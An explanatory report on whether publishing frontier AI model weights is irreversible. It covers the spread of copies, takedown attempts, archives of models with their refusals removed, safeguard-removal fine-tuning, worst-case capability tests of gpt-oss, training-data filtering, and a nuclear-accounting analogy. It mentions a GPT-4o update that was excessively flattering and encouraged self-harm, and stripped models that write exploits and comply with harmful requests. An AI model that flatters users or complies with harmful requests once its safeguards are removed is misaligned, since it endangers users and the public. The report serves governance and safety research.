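# Whether releasing frontier AI model weights is a point of no return for governance

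## Model weights, release and the claim of irreversibility

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Some companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, while others publish them for anyone to download. People who work on AI governance disagree about how much a government can still do after a company publishes them. A common view is that it can do very little, because copies spread, no one can get them back, and everyone can then do whatever the model makes possible. On this view, releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, is a point of no return.

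A point of no return is a moment after which no one can impose or verify a particular limit without an unacceptable burden. Releasing a model's weights may be such a moment for some limits but not for others.

### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large number of simple processing nodes arranged in layers. Each node multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights therefore determine how strongly each connection counts. During training, a program sets them automatically by running examples through the network, measuring the errors in the output and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 30 governments and international bodies contributed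 to.

Pre-training, the initial stage, accounts for most of the expense. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In a cheaper effort, the French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. That is still nearly six million chip-hours.

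Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, with its weights unchanged. Large 4 has one trillion weights but activates only 49 billion at a time, which reduces the computing needed for each answer. The developer pays for training once, and everyone who later obtains the file of weights gets the result without paying for that training. This is the main reason the file matters so much to governance.

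Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model. It usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from the start, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on open weights. How much it changes a model varies widely. In the three weeks between the preview of Large 4 and the publication of its weights, Mistral continued to train the model and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work at a computer's command line, from 28 to 41 percent. Holders of the weights can also change a model without new data by storing the weights at lower precision to save space, removing some of them, or merging several models into one. A popular model soon exists in many versions with different weights, so a rule about who may hold "the model" has to state which altered versions count.

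### Open, closed and leaked models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Open source, as programmers use the term, also requires the training code and an account of the data, so that others can rebuild the model as well as run it. Few releases go that far. Of sixteen notable releases that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers, none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing data hardly matters to the question of irreversibility, because the weights alone are enough to run or alter a model.

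A closed model is one that users reach only through its developer's or a partner's servers. Closed models also vary in how much access they allow. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through access by a chatbot or other application, access by code and access that allows fine-tuning, to downloadable weights. At every level short of downloadable weights, the developer can still refuse a request, close an account, fix a fault for all users at once or switch the model off. Once people can download the weights, the developer loses those powers and can no longer see what people do with the model.

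Weights leak when they leave their holder's control without permission, through theft, an insider, or a recipient who passes them on. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in 2023, shortly after the company began sharing it with researchers. Outright theft is harder to document, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A stolen model is likely to be more capable than a published one, because closed models are on average ahead, and its developer will not have prepared it for use outside the company's servers, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. But the thief may be a single government or gang with every reason not to share it. A leak may therefore give the weights to one more holder or to everyone, and the number of holders affects what a government can still do.

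### Who publishes near-frontier weights

As of late 2026, companies in at least three countries publish the weights of models close to the frontier. The strongest of these models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi brand describes the model as "3T-class", which means it has about three trillion weights. At four bits per weight, a common level of compression, the file is about 1.5 terabytes and fits on one portable drive.

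Amazon (2026) released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on 1 December. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Mistral had released Large 4 in October. Z.ai in China and Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI in the United States also publish weights. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Ergo was 177 days behind.

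Amazon says its customers want to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data, and Mistral offers organisations the power to "own, customize, and control" their AI. Customers want this independence from the developer, but it also makes a release hard to take back. Mistral gave developers, security specialists and government authorities access to Large 4 through its own servers for about three weeks before it published the weights, and it could still have withheld them during that time.

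### The claim in four links

Most writers who call a release irreversible mean something fairly narrow. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call releases "one-directional": a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but cannot close an open one. The second statement carries some weight as testimony, because Z.ai, which publishes near-frontier weights itself, co-wrote the framework. Both statements are about copies. Neither amounts to the conclusion that people often draw from them, that governments have lost the ability to keep a dangerous capability from those who would misuse it. To get from the copies to that conclusion takes a longer argument:

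1. *Copying.* Once weights have left their holder's control, no one can recall every copy.
2. *Verification.* No one can show to a distrustful party that a given state, company or person has no copy left.
3. *Lasting danger.* What the model can do stays dangerous for as long as the copies exist.
4. *No other handle.* No one can control anything else that a holder needs in order to use the copy, such as chips, electricity, skilled staff or laboratory supplies.

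Conclusion: after the release, no government or group of governments can limit who has the dangerous capability in usable form.

The conclusion follows only if all four statements are true, as dropping them one at a time shows. Suppose the copies sat on a few servers whose owners obeyed an order to delete them. The release would then be a damaging mistake that a government could correct. Suppose instead that copies had spread too far to recall, but inspectors could reliably tell whether a particular data centre held one. Two rival states could then agree to give up the model and check each other. Private copies would survive elsewhere, but the agreement would still bind the parties most able to exploit the model.

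The claim of irreversibility depends more on whether the danger lasts. OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-2 language model in 2019. Those copies can no more be recalled than copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but no government has any reason to want them back. Irrecoverable copies are a problem only while the model enables harm that people could not otherwise do. NTIA calls this added harm marginal risk and measures it against closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open weights already in circulation. By that last comparison, a second model of equal ability adds little risk, so the irreversible step is the first release at a given level of capability. A weakness of this measure, as Bengio and colleagues point out, is that a long series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase in the total.

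Model weights do nothing until someone runs them. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and infer that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. If a government can monitor or restrict the computers those actors would use, it has some control over the capability even though it can't control the weights. Physical ingredients offer a similar point of control. An attacker who gets instructions for a pathogen from a model must still obtain the DNA, and the companies that make DNA to order can screen what they sell.

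Each link is also a matter of degree. Even if no one can recall every copy, it may still be possible to remove nearly all of them, and whether the remaining copies matter depends on the harm in question. Making a model harder for casual users to get somewhat helps a government worried about large-scale fraud, but it does almost nothing for one worried about a single group with a biological weapon if that group kept its copy. The strong conclusion is therefore most plausible for harms that a single determined holder can cause, and less plausible for harms that require many holders.

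The comparison with nuclear weapons applies mainly to verification. When the great powers were negotiating over nuclear disarmament in 1955, no inspector could fully account for the existing stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, fissile materials that can sustain a nuclear weapon's chain reaction. A state could have surrendered or diluted its own stock, but it could not have proved to the others that it had kept none back. Model weights raise the same doubt about hidden stocks, and they are harder still to verify because a person who hands over a copy of a file may still have the original.

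### Possession, use, development and harm

The four links concern a limit on possession, meaning who holds a working copy. Governments and companies also set other kinds of limits, and much confusion about irreversibility comes from reasoning as if losing one meant losing all of them.

A limit on use restricts what people do with a model that they may lawfully hold or access. While a model is closed, the developer can enforce such a limit because every request passes through its servers. Once the weights are published, the developer has only weaker means, such as licence terms. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used them anyway. Parties other than the developer could also enforce limits on use. NTIA notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres,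 where a third party owns the machines and could, in principle, be made responsible for what runs on them.

Releasing a model's weights can weaken a limit on developing more capable models, because it gives everyone a starting point that fine-tuning can improve somewhat. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was made by further training Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3. But training a new frontier model from scratch still requires one organisation to control thousands of chips for months, however many copies of older models exist. A treaty capping the size of training runs could in principle take effect while every existing open-weight model stayed in circulation.

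Finally, a government can limit the harm without restricting the model. It can require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, stockpile vaccines, or press hospitals and power companies to keep offline backups and repair flaws in their software. To the extent that these measures work, they work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none, so they remain possible after a release. But a release can make them insufficient if it gives a dangerous ability to more people than the defences can cope with. How much the defences can handle is largely unknown. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most of them are against harms that involve AI.

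## What happens to weights after they are published or leaked

The best-supported part of the case for irreversibility is that no one can recall weights once they have spread. Copies are exact and easy to make, and volunteers have set up archives to keep models available even if the developer and the main hosting site delete their copies. It is much less clear how many people hold a given model, or whether a developer can build limits into the weights that still work once other people have them.

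### From upload to private copy

A release usually starts with an upload to Hugging Face. The developer splits the weights into several large files and posts them with a licence and the settings needed to run them. Some developers require users to accept conditions before downloading. Downloaded files have no connection to the site, so deleting the original page stops new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies.

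Someone with a fast connection can copy a model's weights in a few hours, though training them took the developer months. One trillion weights at eight bits each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second transfers them in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.5 terabytes, takes about 3.3 hours on the same connection and 33 hours on a home connection a tenth as fast.

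Users can also share the files without a website that stores them. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and each person downloading it sends the pieces they already have to others. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model this way in 2023, and NTIA points out that BitTorrent is designed so that no one party controls it. If each holder of a one-terabyte model passes on one full copy every 2.2 hours, one copy becomes 1,024 in 22 hours. Sharing among individuals takes longer because home connections usually upload more slowly, but a delay of a few days is little help to a government that needs weeks to agree on a response.

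Several archives use BitTorrent to guard against deletion. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes one of them, also called LibreAGI, which admits members by application or invitation. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left. On 30 November its public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of which were models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Every entry matched its original on Hugging Face by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any part of the file does. The copies were therefore identical to the originals, and any copies made from them would be too. But the whole catalogue came to about 936 gigabytes, less than a single copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so these volunteers were mostly preserving small models. The originals were also all still on Hugging Face a day later, so no one had yet needed the archive to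 replace them.

Another archive, Pirate Face, overstates what BitTorrent can do when it advertises links to open models that "can never be taken down". A torrent works only while the people sharing it have all its pieces between them, and llama.garden, a similar listing, has a button for reporting models that no one shares any more. An obscure model can therefore disappear from public view, but someone may still have a copy on an unplugged drive, which would leave no public trace.

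An altered version of a model has a different hash, so a hosting site that blocks only exact copies of a banned file will not catch it. Tse and colleagues add that most users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because one capable team can do it and repost the model for others to download. Researchers can sometimes infer which original a model descends from, or they can watermark the weights before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says people can get round both techniques with some effort.

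### How many copies exist

The available counts of downloads and altered models are large but hard to interpret. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025, at more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face alone. Chinese models make up 41 percent of downloads on the site, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), so no single government has authority over all the developers. In July 2026, the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

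None of these figures measures how many people or organizations hold a copy. A company whose servers download a model every time they start can add thousands of downloads, while a copy shared on a drive adds none. The 6,500 altered models include different versions of the same original, and a label does not prove that the alteration worked. Casper and colleagues conclude that the spread and use of open-weight models are difficult to track. A widely used model certainly has too many holders for anyone to visit them one by one. A little-used model might have only a few dozen, but no one would know who they were.

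### Attempts to take weights back

Meta's first LLaMA model is the best-known leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, including one against a download tool on the code-hosting site GitHub, but it couldn't reach the people who already had the files, and copies kept circulating. In July it published a stronger model, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which probably did more than the notices to end demand for the leaked one. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers who withdraw a harmful model deliberately do something similar, since offering a safer replacement can make the harmful model obsolete sooner. That should work on people who simply want a good model, but not on someone who wants the harmful one.

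Microsoft has withdrawn published weights at least twice, and users reposted the models both times. In April 2024 its researchers removed WizardLM-2, a language model, about a day after publishing it, because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the model and reposted it on Hugging Face, as its permissive licence allowed. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled the public page for VibeVoice, a model that generates speech, after finding that people were using it in ways the company had not intended.

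In early October 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader was still offering another version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, and that other uploaders had similar models on the site. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the rest. Its policy bans models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, but it is hard to say whether a model that merely answers every request was designed for either purpose.

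These attempts were all fairly weak: the companies deleted pages and sent notices, but no government tried in any of these cases to make hosting sites, internet providers and users all delete a model. The cases show that copies spread within hours or days, before a developer that regrets a release can act, but they don't establish how far a legal order could reduce the number of copies. Removal can still slow the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute notes. GitHub told NTIA that most public files on the internet are obscure and become widely available only when popular platforms carry them. Taking a model off the main platform deters casual users more than determined ones.

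### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw a faulty version from everyone who uses it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI could not have reversed in the same way. The company can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that the correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. Someone who finds the fault useful will keep the old version.

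The developer can't stop misuse once the weights are out. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The original models' licences may forbid such use, but Tse and colleagues report that people often omit these restrictions when they repost altered versions.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, as Mistral did with Large 4. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and then more users got access through the company's servers. Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Such a delay also gives defenders time to prepare, but it offers no protection once the weights are published. Stokel-Walker found altered versions within three months of the staged release.

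### Theft by a single holder

If a state steals the weights of a closed model and keeps them to itself to deny its rivals the same advantage, everyone else's access to the model is as limited as before. But the developer and its government no longer know who has the model unless they detect the theft and trace it. They may have to plan as though a rival has it, even if no theft took place.

A company has the best chance of containing a leak while the transfer is still going on. If it limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second on the machines that store a one-terabyte model, a thief needs about 93 days to send out the whole file, and the company has that long to notice. An insider with physical access could avoid the limit by carrying out a drive, but the company loses nothing usable if the file on the drive is encrypted and the insider has no key.

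Once a complete, readable copy is outside the company's control, containment depends on finding everyone who has it before they share it, and on having some power over them. That is plausible when an employee takes a copy home and the police seize it the same week, or when a business partner passes the weights to a cooperative contractor, but not when a foreign intelligence service has them. Even in the easy cases, the company has to trust that no one made another copy, because proving deletion is a separate and harder problem. There may also be little time to act, as with LLaMA, where Meta's list of approved recipients stopped being useful about a week after the company announced the model.

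Weights stolen by one party can later become public. The thief may sell them, publish them to embarrass the developer, or lose them to another thief. After a private theft, a government still has ways to impose limits that it would lose after a public release, but it can't rely on keeping them.

### Safeguards that travel with the file

Even if no one can recall the weights, a developer can try to make them less dangerous before they are published or leaked. The most common safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove it. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that the user can switch off. They still help honest businesses and stop some careless misuse.

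Researchers have tried to make refusals and similar safeguards resistant to tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute found that people could undo the methods available in 2025 within minutes. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them grows with the model's size. A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards in place may therefore learn little about the version that others will end up using.

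### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it tested the kind of model an attacker might make from it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers routinely leave the attacker's skills and resources unstated, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare.

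Wallace and colleagues cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to almost zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in each subject and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The training improved the model's biology scores, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an existing open-weight model. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

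In cybersecurity the training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but its improvement on a separate professional-level set was within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

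According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field, and the findings contributed to the decision to publish. METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The study is a much better guide to the risk of a release than a test of refusals, but its estimate could be too low or too high. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools were basic, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. But they did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, which makes those models look weaker than they are and exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

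More fundamentally, the test used the methods of August 2025, and attackers' methods and tools improve while the published weights stay the same. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model that fails a later test, but OpenAI could not do this with weights it had already published. The reassuring results also do not carry over to newer models. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known web browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

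### Filtering the training data

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to train the model on the missing material instead of uncovering what it has already learned.

The most detailed public test is in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models got all the data. For others, a program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program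 reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The test was flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, while random guessing among four options would score 25. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering had not reduced their general knowledge.

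O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on harmless text also left the filter's effect intact but quickly weakened the other safeguards.

These results are encouraging, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which costs roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Wallace and colleagues allowed their attacker $1 million or more. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of Large 4, and no one knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filtering.

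When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models used it without difficulty. One of the other safeguards reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases, because someone who can find the right text through a search engine could read it without the model. That is fair for a small model that answers factual questions, but less convincing for a frontier model that can combine many papers and plan from them.

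OpenAI got a much less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It had filtered out hazardous biology and cut several other biology datasets by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two findings may be compatible. Halving the material on a subject leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their list could catch. OpenAI also didn't compare the same model with and without the cuts. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter probably matter, but say developers publish too little about their filters to compare them properly.

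Filtering seems most promising for subjects that a developer can separate from the rest of what a model should know. Much of the biology relevant to weapons may qualify. Computer security probably doesn't, because finding a flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to repair it or attack it. Tse and colleagues mention that developers might instead confine certain abilities to separate parts of a model during training and leave those parts out of the release. Researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

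### Tying weights to hardware

A developer could also encrypt the weights so that any copy runs only on chips that hold the right key. The developer might then be able to switch the model off by withdrawing the key. Tse and colleagues call such methods promising in concept but say no one has demonstrated them at the scale of a frontier model.

Even a working system for encrypting open weights would have to withstand every user who tried to break it. The chip must decrypt the weights to compute with them, and a single person who extracted the decrypted weights could publish an ordinary copy for everyone else. The restriction would also take away the independence that customers want from open weights. This kind of encryption suits closed models better because the developer controls the chips and knows who has access to them, so the main task is to ensure that stolen weights will not run.

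## Why hidden nuclear material could not be ruled out

Nuclear negotiators in 1955 had good reason to worry about hidden stocks. The United States and Britain later published accounts of their own plutonium and enriched uranium, and even they could not make the figures balance.

### The talks of 1955

In 1954 Britain and France proposed a staged plan for nuclear disarmament and cuts in conventional forces, and that September the Soviet Union agreed to use it as the basis for a treaty. The talks resumed in a United Nations subcommittee in early 1955. In March the US delegation raised the difficulty of "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials", and doubted that any plan then in prospect could guarantee that every weapon would be eliminated.

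The Soviet Union made a similar admission on 10 May, recognising "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret. The American statement was about material that already existed, but both governments accepted that inspectors might not find what a state wanted to hide. In January 1956 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States lacked the equipment to detect every nuclear test. A test explosion is much easier to detect from a distance than a sealed container in a warehouse.

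Diplomats turned to preventing surprise attack, for instance by letting each side photograph the other from the air. From 1956 they also sought to stop future production, which would have left existing stocks in place. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) finds that both governments used disarmament proposals as propaganda and never let diplomacy override their military plans. A government that wanted to keep its weapons had good reason to say that abolition could not be verified, whether or not that was true. Stronger evidence that the problem was real came four decades later, when the United States and Britain tried to account for all the nuclear material they had made.

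### How the accounts work

A government checks its fissile material much as a shop checks its stockroom. It works out from its records how much it should have, measures how much it does have, and compares the two:

*expected stock = production + receipts − use − losses − transfers to others*

*material unaccounted for = expected stock − measured stock*

Use includes weapons tests and fuel that reactors consume, and losses include waste and radioactive decay. A positive result means some material appears to be missing, and a negative one means the government has more than its records can explain. US agencies have called the result the "inventory difference" since 1978, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, still uses the older term.

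The US government made or received 111.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and September 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012). It exploded 3.4 tonnes in war and in tests and discarded another 3.4 tonnes as waste. Reactor use, decay and transfers to industry and other countries removed a further 2.4 tonnes. After an adjustment of 0.1 tonnes for rounding and secret transactions, the government should have had 102.3 tonnes. It had 99.5 tonnes, which left 2.8 tonnes unaccounted for.

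Accounting for uranium takes an extra step, because only the isotope uranium-235 sustains the chain reaction in these weapons. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent. *Highly Enriched Uranium*, a history the Department of Energy released in 2006, therefore balances the department's stock by the weight of uranium-235 alone. The department held 620.3 tonnes in September 1996 and could not account for another 3.2 tonnes. It lists those 3.2 tonnes as a removal, alongside waste and weapons tests, so its expected and measured stocks appear to agree exactly. Adding the 3.2 tonnes back gives an expected stock of 623.5 tonnes, the figure James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace uses in his lecture slides, *Verification issues*.

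The 3.2 tonnes is a net figure, in which surpluses at some sites partly offset shortages at others. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee was about 1,017 kilograms short, while the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had 422 kilograms more than its records accounted for. The total also leaves out any discrepancy at the gaseous diffusion plants, where highly enriched uranium was a small part of a much larger flow and the department had no practical way to measure it separately.

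*Plutonium and Aldermaston*, which Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2000, covers the plutonium that went in and out of Aldermaston, the site that makes the fissile parts of British warheads. It records 16.83 tonnes entering and 13.61 tonnes leaving, so 3.22 tonnes should have remained in March 1999. Auditors found 3.51 tonnes, 0.29 tonnes more than the records could explain.

### From tonnes to weapons

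Whether these gaps matter depends on how much material a weapon needs. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading this as the minimum needed for a bomb. The IAEA defines it as roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make an explosive device, allowing for material lost in manufacturing. The American uranium gap and the IAEA's uranium figure both refer to contained uranium-235, so the gap can be divided by the IAEA's figure without conversion.

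| Stock | Expected (tonnes) | Measured (tonnes) | Unaccounted for (tonnes) | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium, 1994 | 102.3 | 99.5 | 2.8 | 350 |
| US enriched uranium, 1996 (uranium-235 only) | 623.5 | 620.3 | 3.2 | 128 |
| UK plutonium, 1999 | 3.22 | 3.51 | −0.29 | 36 more than expected |

The number of weapons represented by the American plutonium gap depends on how much plutonium each weapon is assumed to need. According to Moore, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for its own purposes because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. At 4 kilograms each, the gap is enough for 700 weapons instead of 350.

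The British surplus should worry an inspector as much as a shortage would, even though nothing seems to be missing. If Britain had declared only the 3.22 tonnes of plutonium in its records and hidden the rest, its books would have balanced, and the hidden plutonium would have been enough for about 36 weapons. Outsiders can also struggle to tell a surplus from a shortage. Acton reports that Britain found 0.22 tonnes more enriched uranium than it expected, whereas *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) describes the same 0.22 tonnes as a shortfall.

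### Why the books do not balance

Poor measurement is the most likely explanation for the American gaps. Some material sticks to pipes, ducts and filters, where it is hard to measure, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) notes that operators may recover part of it only when they dismantle the plant. Waste causes a more persistent error. Any material discarded without being recorded appears to be missing, and *Highly Enriched Uranium* explains that if a plant regularly fails to measure small amounts in its waste, the errors add up over the years instead of cancelling out.

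The timing and location of the plutonium gap are consistent with measurement error. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the Department of Energy's 1996 history, dates 68 percent of the gap to before the late 1960s, when instruments and estimates of reactor output were less accurate. The sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest discrepancies.

Cleaning up the old plants had reduced the gap to 2.4 tonnes by 2009. Workers had recovered 0.3 tonnes at Rocky Flats in Colorado and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford in Washington State. The Department of Energy attributes another 0.8 tonnes to waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. Estimates for individual waste sites can be far off. According to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, one underground disposal structure at Hanford may have contained 150 kilograms of plutonium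 instead of the 27 kilograms on record, a difference of 15 significant quantities.

In Britain the weak point was incomplete records. The original documents for Sellafield's early shipments to Aldermaston had been destroyed, although the annual accounts survived, and the records do not identify who sent 0.37 tonnes of Aldermaston's plutonium. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* concludes that no state with such a programme will ever account for all its material with absolute accuracy. The ministry still thought the accounting worthwhile, because it was a sign of good faith and showed that the declared stock was broadly consistent with past production.

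None of this proves that the missing American material is in the waste. *Plutonium Removals* acknowledges that ruling out theft as the cause of a small discrepancy would be imprudent, and says the department therefore investigates each one. The department can at least check its guards' reports and its staff. A foreign inspector has less information, and Acton observes that an ordinary accounting gap cannot be told apart from diversion, the secret removal of material for weapons, by the figures alone.

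A gap of zero wouldn't rule out hidden material either, because the expected stock depends on what a state says it has used up. Acton points out that no one can accurately verify how much material has exploded in a test, burned in a reactor or gone into waste. A state that wanted to keep a tonne of plutonium could claim to have exploded it. The American figure for plutonium used in war and tests, 3.4 tonnes, is larger than the country's plutonium gap.

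### How much a state could hide

The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) shows why the amount of material a state could safely hide is much smaller than the margin of error in inspectors' estimates. Suppose a state has 100 tonnes and inspectors can estimate its stock to within 2 tonnes either way, with 95 percent confidence. They raise the alarm only if the state declares less than the bottom of their range.

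If the state hides 0.4 tonnes and declares 99.6, the inspectors will object only if their estimate exceeds 101.6 tonnes, which happens about 6 percent of the time. If it hides 2 tonnes, the full margin of error, and declares 98, they will object whenever their estimate exceeds 100 tonnes, which happens half the time. A cautious state would therefore hide only about a fifth of the margin of error.

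The National Academies put that margin at no less than 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium, and judged from this that Russia and the United States could each confidently hide enough material for several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could each hide enough for one or two dozen, and Pakistan, Israel and India enough for one or two at most. These estimates cover only what a state could hide from the accountants, and an informer or an intercepted message might still reveal it. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors' errors are random. A consistent mistake, such as underestimating how much a reactor produced, could make hiding material easier.

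A secret reserve of a few hundred weapons changes little while both sides keep thousands, but if everyone else has given up their weapons, even a dozen might let one state coerce the rest. Accounts with an error of a few percent may therefore be good enough for a treaty that only reduces arsenals. Acton asks how small the uncertainty would have to be at zero weapons, and leaves the question open.

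Direct searches for the material are unlikely to make up for the error in the accounts. The National Academies note that a building the size of a house could hold enough for hundreds of weapons and would need few staff and no visible guards. Instruments can detect radiation from plutonium and enriched uranium only from about 100 metres or less, and shielding blocks it easily. The National Academies consider human sources the surest way to find such a store, and suggest that treaties could require states to protect citizens who report one. A government planning to cheat could screen its staff but never be certain that all of them would stay loyal.

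### Evidence in reactors and waste

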